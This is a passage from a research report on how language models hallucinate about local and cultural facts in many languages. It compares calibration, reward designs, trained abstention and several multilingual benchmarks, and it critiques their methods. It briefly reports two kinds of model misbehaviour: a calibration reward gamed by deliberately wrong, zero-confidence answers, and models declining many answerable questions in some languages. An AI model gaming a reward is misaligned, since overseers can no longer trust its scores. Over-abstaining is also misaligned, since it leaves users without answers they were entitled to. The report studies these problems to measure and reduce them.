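Wang and colleagues did this with the confidence models stated in words. Under high penalties, it improved the average score on Humanity's Last Exam for all ten models they list. GPT-5-nano, for example, went from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every score stayed below zero, so refusing all the questions would still have scored higher. The stated confidence was useful for ranking answers but much too high.

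To correct for this overconfidence, Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its own answer was true, and then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a realistic probability. At a threshold of 50%, the system answered 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. At 75%, it answered 17% of questions, with 82% correct, and at 90%, it answered 4%, with 89% correct. Models with the added "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% of questions whatever the threshold.

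This correction requires an extra query for each answer and a set of questions with known answers, which should resemble the ones users will ask. When Moon made the correction with general trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the system answered too readily. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had refused them all. A correction based on well-known subjects could fail in the same way on questions about a poorly documented community.

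### Training models to state their doubt

Developers can also change what a model learns during post-training. They usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Like the benchmarks described earlier, this scoring does not reward a model for expressing doubt.

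Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the score. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is:

- reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.16 if it reports 40% confidence and −0.09 if it reports 90%. The average reward is always highest when the model reports its true chance of being right.

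Damani and colleagues also prove that the model can't gain by giving a worse answer. Under earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. A full answer required combining two of the paragraphs, and they removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including SimpleQA and school mathematics. Calibration error is in percentage points, and length is in tokens per response on the similar questions.

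| Training | Right, similar questions | Calibration error | Right, other sets | Calibration error | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 | not given |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 | 92 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 | 249 |
| The same, without written analysis of doubt | 61.7% | 9 | 56.5% | 26 | 113 |

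The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on, but lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. In the full version, the model writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and uses nearly three times as many tokens. Most of the benefit remains without the analysis.

The results were weaker on unfamiliar material. The calibration error was 21 points, which is large, though less than half that of ordinary training. The model's confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately well (AUROC 0.68), and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Still, this training addresses confident falsehoods more directly than most remedies, because the model can offer its best guess while showing the user how uncertain it is. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model expresses during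 its reasoning.

### Training models to abstain

Another approach is to score abstentions separately in the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) scores abstentions at 0 and wrong answers at −1, so the model does better to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varies the penalty for wrong answers by use, and suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 99%.

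In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained at first, even on questions it couldn't answer. After training with a reward that favored admitting uncertainty over making an error, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can directly control the balance between accuracy and hallucination by changing the size of the reward for abstaining.

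These methods risk teaching a model to abstain too early. Many of them compare several attempts at the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Near the start of training, a group may contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions are reinforced. Soon the model abstains on every attempt, no attempt scores above the average, and the model stops learning. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and finds that it can keep accuracy from improving or even lower it.

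Trained abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, it answered 1% of questions. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. A version trained at four thresholds adjusted better to the threshold, answering 64% of questions at 30% and 5% at 75%, but with the same added line it again answered 93%. The models were small and the training runs limited, so larger developers may get better results, but these findings are still a reason to test abstention under several wordings before relying on it.

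### When an abstention serves the user

All these methods, except those that only report doubt, reduce wrong answers partly by withholding answers, including some right ones. Whether fewer wrong answers are worth the loss of some right ones depends on what the user will do with the answer.

Suppose a traveler asks an assistant when a small town holds its annual procession. The assistant's best guess, 14 August, has a 60% chance of being right. A correct answer saves the traveler a phone call to the town hall, which we value at €5. After a wrong answer, the traveler buys a nonrefundable €60 train ticket for the wrong day. If the assistant says it doesn't know, the traveler makes the call and neither gains nor loses.

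Answering then produces an average loss of €21 (0.6 × €5 − 0.4 × €60). The assistant should abstain unless its chance of being right is above about 92% (60/65). Another person asks the same question out of curiosity and would lose only about €2 from believing the wrong date. For this person, answering produces an average gain of €2.20 (0.6 × €5 − 0.4 × €2), and the assistant should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 29%.

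For every 100 questions, the consistency check removed 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers and 19 of its wrong ones. Using the same values as before, if people like the traveler asked all the questions, they would lose €50 in saved phone calls and avoid €1,140 in wasted tickets. People who asked out of curiosity would also lose €50 but avoid only €38 of harm, so the check would leave them €12 worse off.

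An assistant can seldom tell which kind of user it has, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests. The calculation also assumes that the 60% figure is reliable. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule rewards a model for abstaining at the right time but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of success.

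For the traveler, a better reply than a bare date or a refusal is "Possibly 14 August, but I'm not sure, so check with the town hall before you book." This gives the curious user a date and warns the traveler not to buy a ticket yet. Most of the trials above would count it as either an answer or an abstention, so their results would not reflect the value of giving a date with a warning. That value also depends on whether people notice the warning and act on it.

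## Tests on local facts in many languages

Most of the tests so far asked questions in English about subjects that people write about internationally. To find out whether confident falsehoods are more common on culturally specific content, researchers have to ask about local facts. They also have to distinguish cases where a model never learned a fact from cases where it knows the fact but does worse in the language of the question. The broadest evidence comes from MSQA, the test in eleven languages that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. Many cultural tests report only accuracy, but MSQA also separates wrong answers from abstentions.

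### Questions from local sources

MSQA has 1,064 questions: 151 in English, 150 in Chinese, and between 80 and 95 each in French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Indonesian and Malay. Native speakers wrote them using encyclopedias, academic archives, legal databases, local news and folklore websites. One Malay question is about how many times mourners at a Murut Kolor funeral strike a particular gong at the end, for a man and for a woman. A Russian question is about where and when the first congress of Tver's district doctors opened (in Tver, on 7 June 1871). Others are closer to trivia, such as one on the symbol in a British pottery's maker's mark from 1947. The test therefore measures models' knowledge of obscure facts as well as their knowledge of cultures.

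Each of 21 models answered every question five times, in the question's original language and without multiple-choice options. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the answers. It marked replies that lacked the right answer as wrong if they made a concrete false claim, and as non-committal if they were refusals, expressions of uncertainty or general background. The share of wrong answers is therefore a reasonable measure of confident falsehoods.

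Fourteen of the 21 models got more than half the questions wrong. Apart from two Claude models, none abstained on more than about a tenth of the questions. The table compares three models' results with their results on AA-Omniscience, the English test of specialist knowledge described earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the hallucination rates for that test in April, and some of the other figures are calculated from those rates and the index scores that Jackson and colleagues list.

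| Model | MSQA: right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience: right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 96% | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 92% | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 36% | 46% | 20% | 36% |

Gemini's hallucination rate is much higher on MSQA, but this doesn't show that cultural questions make models guess more, because the two tests also differ in their instructions, languages and graders. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident, while Chen and colleagues describe no such instruction. The cultural questions weren't harder for Gemini, which got more of them right than the specialist ones. It gave more wrong answers because it attempted nearly everything. Opus 4.7 behaved almost the same way on both tests.

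The choice of score also changes the ranking, though Gemini leads either way. Chen and colleagues use the F-score, which puts GPT-5.5 second and Opus 4.7 seventh. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Opus 4.7 rises to second with a score of 17.8, and GPT-5.5 falls to fourth with 11.9.

### Changes between model versions

Several developers had both older and newer models in the test. The table shows three of them.

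| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5% | 51.4% | 4.1% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 46.6% | 3.4% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 6.8% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 36% |

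The share of right answers rose by almost 11 percentage points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, and the share of wrong answers fell by 8. The newer model can correctly answer more questions about local facts, so it has fewer occasions to make something up, but when it lacks the answer, it says so even less often than before. DeepSeek's models changed in the same way.

Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction. Opus 4.7's abstention rate was 21 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, while its share of correct answers was 8.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 12.4 points lower. If Opus 4.6 had withheld that many answers at random, its share of correct answers would have fallen by about 12 points and its share of wrong answers by only 9. So the newer model seems to have been better than chance at selecting which answers to withhold.

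Opus 4.7 had higher F-scores than Opus 4.6 in French, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, but its score fell from 43.9 to 11.3 in Chinese, from 51.0 to 16.9 in Thai and from 59.0 to 30.8 in Russian. Chen and colleagues describe the low Chinese and Thai scores as a collapse that shows unstable cultural coverage. But an F-score also falls when a model declines to answer, and the published totals suggest that the scores fell for this reason.

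Opus 4.7 probably left some of the Chinese and Thai questions unanswered. If it had attempted all 245, its F-score would equal its accuracy, and it would have got about 212 of them wrong. But it gave only about 231 wrong answers per run in the whole test, which would leave an implausibly low 19 for the other 819 questions. If its Chinese answers were as reliable as its answers overall (64.5% right when it attempted a question), its Chinese F-score of 11.3 means that it answered only about one Chinese question in ten.

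A model that declines nine in ten Chinese questions makes few false statements in Chinese, but it isn't much use to people who ask in Chinese. It must also be declining many questions it could answer correctly, given how well its predecessor did. It is unclear why Opus 4.7 would do this in some languages and not in others. Culture need not be the reason, because abstention can shift with language even in mathematics. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that a problem might have no solution, a model adapted to Greek and one adapted to French each abstained most in the language it was adapted to. Each also rejected more solvable problems in that language.

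### Confidence and repeated answers

In a separate run, Chen and colleagues asked models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. For most models, only 20% to 50% of the answers given with more than 90% confidence were right. Calibration error ranged from 34 points for GPT-5.2, the best result, to 68 for Qwen3-Next, the worst. A user who relied on these scores to decide which claims about a local custom to check would check very few.

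The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The prompt described each model as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, which may have encouraged high scores, although it also asked the model to acknowledge blind spots. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error of 39 points is also hard to reconcile with its 68% accuracy in the main test, because a model with that accuracy can overstate its confidence by at most 32 points on average. Either Gemini was less accurate in this run, or it also understated its confidence on many answers.

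Chen and colleagues did not ask for confidence on non-cultural questions, so their run can't show that culture makes overconfidence worse. The small models described earlier reported near-maximum confidence on all sorts of questions. The harm may still be greater on local facts, because a model that is 95% confident about everything misleads users more often on topics where it makes more errors.

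Chen and colleagues also had models answer each question up to 32 times. One measure counted a question as right if any answer was right, and the other only if every answer was right. The gap between the two scores grew wide, which the researchers take as a sign of unstable knowledge. But with 32 attempts, a wide gap is almost unavoidable. A model that is right only 10% of the time has a 97% chance of being right at least once, and one that is right 95% of the time has only a 19% chance of being right every time.

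The variation does matter for remedies, because the consistency check described earlier would catch wrong answers that keep changing when a question is repeated. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a check. They report that both measures stayed low on questions where models had little or no relevant knowledge, but that result doesn't show whether a model repeated one wrong answer or gave a different one each time.

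### Web search and evidence in English

Every MSQA question has at least one source with a web address, so a sufficiently good search should find the answer. Chen and colleagues gave several models the same search results to use alongside their own knowledge. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%, less than half its accuracy in the main test, so this experiment probably used harder questions.

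Another comparison varied both the language and the use of search.

| Language of the question | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| English translation | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Translation helped about as much as search did, and combining them added nothing. These gains are far smaller than on HalluHard, where search halved one model's failure rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index local sources poorly and that models sometimes fail to use the evidence they receive. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested only one search system, which fetched results once and passed them to the model. An assistant that can rephrase its query in Thai, open a regional archive and search again might do much better.

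An audit of the 913 non-English questions found direct evidence in English for only 43 (4.7%). Chen and colleagues call the audit conservative, and it may have missed some English sources. Even so, Gemini's F-score was above 50 in all ten other languages, so it must have learned most of those answers from non-English text. Training on local text also seems to help small models. On the 84 French questions, CroissantLLM, a model built with French in mind, got 11 right, while a Qwen model of the same size got 3. The numbers are tiny and the models differ in other ways, but the difference fits the argument about one-off facts, which implies that poorly documented facts are the problem.

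The kinds of error fit this too. Of the wrong answers, 47% confused one custom, belief or symbol with another, 21% mixed up historical events or dates, and 19% missed a local term or idiom. The wrong answers often had the right region or topic but substituted something more widely known, which resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy.

### How the questions and the grading affect the scores

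Chen and colleagues tried their draft questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao. If a question produced more than three right answers in five runs, reviewers looked at it again and could revise it, replace it or move it to another level of difficulty. This is a sensible way to avoid an easy test, but the resulting error rates don't describe the cultural questions people usually ask. Later models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and ByteDance probably share some gaps with their predecessors, so this method may also have favored Gemini and Claude in the ranking.

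Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models tested and also the grader. To check for favoritism, human annotators regraded 600 responses and agreed with Gemini's grades on 98% of them, with the same rate for Gemini's own responses. However, the check covered only whether answers were right, while the hallucination rate depends on distinguishing wrong answers from abstentions. It also left out English and Chinese, the two languages with the most questions.

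The answer key may also contain errors. Chen and colleagues' examples of models' mistakes include a question about when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal. They give the answer as 1916, but the correct year is 1815. This could be a misprint in the paper, but if the key has the same date, the test marked correct answers as wrong.

The ranking of languages is the least reliable result. Averaged over the 21 models, the F-score was 54 in Portuguese, 52 in French and English, 51 in Spanish, 35 in Malay and 27 in Japanese. The amount of text available in each language can't alone explain these scores, because English would then lead by a wide margin and Japanese would not come last. Chen and colleagues explain that the Portuguese questions are easier than average and that the Japanese set contains more questions about deep history and belief. A subset of about 80 questions also has a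 margin of error of about 9 points, judging by the 2.5 points they report for the whole test. MSQA can therefore show that a model fails on many local facts, but not whether the language, the culture or the choice of questions made one subset harder than another.

### Arabic questions with and without cultural content

One way to isolate the effect of culture is to compare cultural questions with other questions in the same language. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) allows this comparison with 827 questions in Arabic, 308 of which require knowledge of Arab culture. One asks what people in Bahrain call a medium-sized shaari fish, and another asks what the payment a pearl diver received mid-season was called. Human annotators reviewed answers from 17 models and counted a false answer as a hallucination only if it was worded without doubt. This criterion is very close to this report's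 definition of a confident falsehood.

GPT-5 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 25.2% of all questions and 33.4% of the cultural ones. Because the overall rate includes the cultural questions, the table separates them from the rest. The rates for the non-cultural questions are calculated from the published rates. Each rate is a share of all questions asked in that group.

| Model | Cultural questions | Other questions |
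|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 79% | 57% |
| Allam (Arabic) | 69% | 68% |
| Fanar (Arabic) | 84% | 76% |
| Jais (Arabic) | 76% | 83% |

Of the 17 models, all but Jais gave confident false answers more often on the cultural questions. The gap was large even for the best models. Poor command of Arabic can't easily explain it, because both groups of questions are in Arabic.

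Part of the gap comes from how Alansari and Luqman chose the questions. They started with 1,153 and dropped those on which two or fewer of the 17 models hallucinated, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more to target weaknesses they had observed, including historical and cultural terms. The cultural questions also overlap with other difficult kinds, since about half concern history and 128 are adversarial, meaning their wording invites a mistake. The overall hallucination rates are therefore much higher than a user would see on ordinary questions, and the cultural questions may be harder partly because they are more obscure or more misleading. The prompt also asked for brief answers without details, which left the models little room to hedge.

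The Arabic models' poor results show that fluency in a language doesn't guarantee knowledge of its idioms. One question gives a saying about reddening one's eyes, puffing out one's cheeks and holding one's hands, which means to suppress anger and not rush to punish somebody. Allam's answer was that somebody had helped or served the speaker. The results don't prove that specialization is useless, because the Arabic models have roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and most of the others are far larger.

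### The effect of language alone

The opposite approach is to test models without requiring them to know the facts already. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in it. Their test, MultiWikiQHalluA, covers English, German, Danish and Icelandic. If a model adds something the passage doesn't support, the reason can't be that the answer was missing from its training text. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported word or fragment.

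| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did worst in Icelandic, the language with the least text available. Since the passages supply the answers, this gap looks like an effect of language alone. The gap shrinks in larger models, though not steadily.

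The main doubt is that detector errors may account for some of the Icelandic excess. Thoresen and Smart trained the detector, a small program that flags unsupported text, using false answers generated by GPT-5-mini. It classified about 90% of word fragments correctly in German and Danish, but they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with fewer resources. Icelandic words also tend to break into more fragments, which gives the detector more chances to make an error. The models tested are also small and fairly old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about leading assistants.

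*SWORD* (2026) also uses the same facts in every language. It turned entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into 2,500 statements in each of eight languages and asked models whether each statement was true. Accuracy varied by language. Some models hardly ever chose "unsure", so their lower accuracy in some languages came from wrong judgments.

### Varying language and country together

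In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) varied both country and language in one experiment. They wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate, and asked them about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. They asked each question in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

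| Questions about | In English | In Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Britain | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| United States | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In English, models scored about 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores on Nigeria by 9 points. From this, Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters much more than language. In percentage points, that is true for Nigeria, but switching to Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on the other two countries, where models knew more to begin with and their scores could fall further.

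The drops in accuracy are more consistent when measured as proportions. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English reduces accuracy by 44%, whether the question is about Nigeria or Britain. Asking about Nigeria instead of Britain reduces it by 59% in both languages. The two effects seem to multiply when someone asks about Nigeria in Yorùbá.

The effect of language nearly disappears in the strongest models. GPT-5.6 got 28% of the questions about Nigeria right in English and an average of 27% in the four Nigerian languages, and Claude Opus 5 got 28% and 24%. Both also kept nearly all of their accuracy on Britain and the United States when the question was in a Nigerian language. But no model got more than 31% of the questions about Nigerian statistics right in any language, while the three strongest scored between 66% and 79% on the other two countries in English.

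Asking the question in a Nigerian language but requesting the answer in English changed average accuracy by less than 2 points. This rules out trouble with writing the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also take it as proof that the models lack the facts, but accuracy was higher when the question was in English. The models must therefore sometimes contain a fact but misinterpret the question or fail to connect it to that fact.

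The study also counts refusals as wrong, and its prompt requires an answer and nothing else, so the results show missing knowledge but not how often models state falsehoods confidently. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey report for 2024, which may have appeared rarely or not at all in some models' training data. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on items about the 2006 census, but there are only three such items.

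Health statistics aren't culture in the usual sense either. Afolabi and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5 a larger set of questions in English about all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of the questions on culture and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on statistics. The questions on culture and politics concern prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. Together with MSQA, these results suggest that "cultural" questions vary greatly in difficulty. A recent model can answer nearly all questions about facts found in a guidebook but few about facts found only in a local archive or a table in a government report.

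### Whether to ask in the local language

If a fact appears mainly in local sources, a model might have better access to it in the local language than in English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Masked Advantage* with multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and about 80 models. They first measured the difference in performance between the local language and English on questions without cultural content, which shows how well a model handles the language. They then subtracted this from the same difference on culture-specific questions. Any remaining advantage for the local language should reflect better access to cultural knowledge.

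The differences are measured in log-odds. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in English, the average results correspond to about a 49% chance in Chinese when the question has no cultural content and 71% when it concerns Chinese culture. For Telugu and Nepali, the figures are 31% for questions with no cultural content and 53% for cultural questions, so models still did better in English, but by much less on cultural questions. After the subtraction, the local language had an advantage in 98% of model-language combinations.

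Translation may account for part of this. The cultural questions were originally in the local language, and Zhang and colleagues had an AI model translate them into English. The questions without cultural content came from a set that others had translated from English. If translation makes a question harder to answer, it would favor the local language on the cultural questions and English on the rest, which is the pattern they found. Native speakers removed poor translations, so the effect is probably small, but it would bias the results toward the paper's conclusion.

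Other studies differ on which language produces better answers. In *CulturALL* (2026), accuracy was 36.4% on English translations of culturally grounded tasks, about 8% lower than on the original prompts. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models did better in the original language in every case. But translation into English raised the score on MSQA by 4 points, and average scores on NaijaFacts were higher in English than in the Nigerian languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that accuracy on the same questions about 29 regions varied significantly across six languages.

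The local language seems to work best when the model handles it well, as leading models do with Chinese or French, and English is often better when it doesn't. None of these comparisons measured how often models declined to answer, so they don't show which language produces fewer confident falsehoods.

### The newest models

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 are the most recent models in any of these tests, and only NaijaFacts covers them. None of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or the Gemini 4 models. This gap is important because, according to Artificial Analysis, the Gemini 4 models guess much less on the current version of AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the earlier one.

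If that restraint carried over to MSQA, a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% would get about 4% of the questions wrong instead of 30%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's own restraint did not carry over to MSQA, where it abstained on fewer than 3% of the questions. To find out whether the newer models do better, researchers would need to run them on MSQA twice, with and without the instruction to answer only if confident, and report abstentions separately for each language.

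## Tests on ambiguous and disputed cultural matters

MSQA and similar tests deliberately leave out a large part of culture. Chen and colleagues revised any draft question that lacked a single clear answer, which removed questions that members of a community would answer differently. In the Indian survey described earlier, Madhusudan and colleagues dropped 96 of their 611 questions because no region had an agreed answer. Only 132 questions had an agreed answer within every one of the five regions, and that answer was the same across regions for just 52 of them.

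People don't always agree on whether a question has a single answer. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models portray Indian life, pairs of reviewers checked a set of cultural questions. The two reviewers in a pair agreed 82% of the time on whether the proposed answer was correct, but only 69% of the time on whether it was the only correct one.

### Four cases

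When a custom varies within a community, an answer that describes only what most people do is incomplete. An answer is false if it says that everyone follows the majority practice or presents a small minority's practice as the general rule.

People may dispute the meaning of a ritual or the origin of a dish. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, an answer that takes one side without acknowledging that informed people disagree is overconfident, though nobody can show that it is false. An answer is false if it claims that everyone accepts its view, or if the evidence rules that view out. The mathematical results described earlier don't cover such disputes.

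The meaning of a word can also vary by region. In much of northern England, "tea" can mean the evening meal, while elsewhere it usually means a drink or an afternoon snack. If somebody asks when the English have tea, an answer that covers only one meaning is incomplete. If they add that they are staying with a family in Leeds who use the word for the evening meal, an answer about sandwiches at four o'clock is false.

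Finally, a question can have a false premise, such as "Why do hosts in Indonesia open presents as soon as they receive them?" According to *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), hosts there usually put the present aside and open it later. An explanation that accepts the premise is false. This case is the easiest of the four to measure because researchers can write such questions with a known correct response.

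### An invented example: what mourners wear

Suppose 60% of families in a town wear white after a death, 30% wear black and 10% wear ordinary clothes. A visitor asks a chatbot what mourners there wear.

| Answer | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Everyone wears white." | False, because 40% of families don't |
| "Mourners wear black." | False as a general rule, though right for 30% of families |
| "Mourners wear white." | Incomplete: right for most families, but silent about the rest |
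| "The family you are visiting will wear white." | Overconfident: 60% likely to be right, but stated as certain |
| "Most families wear white, some wear black and a few wear ordinary clothes, so ask the family." | Accurate, and useful to the visitor |

A test could easily miss these differences. Suppose the testers ask five families chosen at random and accept an answer if at least four agree, the rule Madhusudan and colleagues used within each region. The testers have a 34% chance of recording "white" as the correct answer, a 3% chance of recording "black", and a 63% chance of finding no agreement and dropping the question. If they keep the question, a chatbot that answers "white" without qualification will get full marks about nine times out of ten.

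Checks for guessing can also go wrong. Suppose a model has accurate information about how many families follow each custom and names one at random in those proportions. It would give the same answer twice only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), so the consistency check described earlier would make it abstain the other 54% of the time. A model that always answered "white" would pass every time. The check therefore can't distinguish answers that vary because a community's customs vary from answers that vary because the model lacks information.

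### Regional customs and terms in India

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that named the region. Fully correct answers made up 13% to 21% of the total, and partly correct answers made up 61% to 75%. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 gave too much information. For example, participants from West India agreed that people there avoid black on auspicious holidays, but models added rules about mourning, the new moon and particular weekdays. Some of these additions may be true of some families, but the grading would still count them as faults, so the low share of fully correct answers partly reflects a strict standard.

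In a second experiment, the question didn't name a region, and models had to choose between the answers that different regions had given. An unbiased model would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models chose Central India's answer 25% to 29% of the time and West India's 13% to 18%. They couldn't reply that the answer depends on the region, so the experiment shows which customs they treat as typical of India but not whether they would have mentioned the others.

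Bhagat and colleagues studied what models write when they aren't asked a direct question. They first had GPT-4 write stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in particular places, then showed the stories to nine people in focus groups and 15 more in individual sessions. They used the readers' comments to define seven categories of misrepresentation: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, language errors and logical errors.

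Some of the comments show that a description's accuracy can depend on region and family. One story used "rangoli", a general Indian term, for the decorative art at a Kolkata wedding instead of the Bengali "alpana". Another described Kashi Yatra, in which the groom pretends to renounce worldly life. A participant objected that this was not a ritual in their culture, but Tamil Brahmin weddings do include it.

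In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages each read five stories set in their own area. Six models wrote the 540 stories in English and 13 Indic languages. The annotators marked 2,925 misrepresentations, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

That 88% includes spelling mistakes and clichés. Only one person read each story, and the study had no human-written stories for comparison. Fiction doesn't claim to be true, so a wrong detail in a story isn't a confident falsehood in the usual sense, although a reader who doesn't know the place may well believe it.

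Misrepresentations were much more frequent in the Indic languages, but language errors accounted for most of the increase. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the languages with the least text available, apparently because those stories contained fewer cultural details. Stories set in small towns and villages had more cultural and factual errors than those set in large cities.

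Bhagat and colleagues then turned the marked passages into 1,683 questions to test whether the models had lacked the relevant knowledge. On average, the models correctly answered 77% of the English questions and 60% of the Indic ones. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions that came from a model's own stories.

| Model | Misrepresentations per story | All English questions | Own stories, English | Own stories, Indic |
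|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 82% | 87% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 86% | 78% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 72% | 74% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 79% | 76% | 57% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 72% | 71% | 63% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69% | 72% | 37% |

Most models could answer most questions about things they had got wrong in their own stories. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the knowledge but fail to apply it when they write freely. This is probably right, but answering the questions was easier than writing the stories. About 43% of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so a model could guess. A question can also reveal that there is an error to find, as when one asks which of three dishes from Odisha people don't usually serve at wedding feasts.

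Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story but also mentioned the fewest dishes, garments, rituals and other cultural items. It mentioned 46 per story, compared with 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can avoid cultural mistakes by being vague, much as it can avoid wrong answers by abstaining.

### False premises

Arif and colleagues tested how models respond when a prompt misstates a custom. They created 9,261 everyday situations from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site with profiles of 75 countries, and asked three open models what a person should do in each. When the prompt named only the country, Llama 3.1 8B's answers matched the documented custom 58% of the time, Gemma 3 12B's 63% and Qwen3.5 27B's 75%. When the prompt also stated the opposite custom as fact, those rates fell to 18%, 16% and 43%, respectively.

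The drop occurred because the false statement overrode knowledge the models still had. On questions they had answered correctly when given only the country, the models kept to the right answer only 26%, 24% and 52% of the time with the false statement present. When the researchers blocked or erased the statement inside the models while the models were answering, the share of correct answers on these questions rose to between 86% and 93%.

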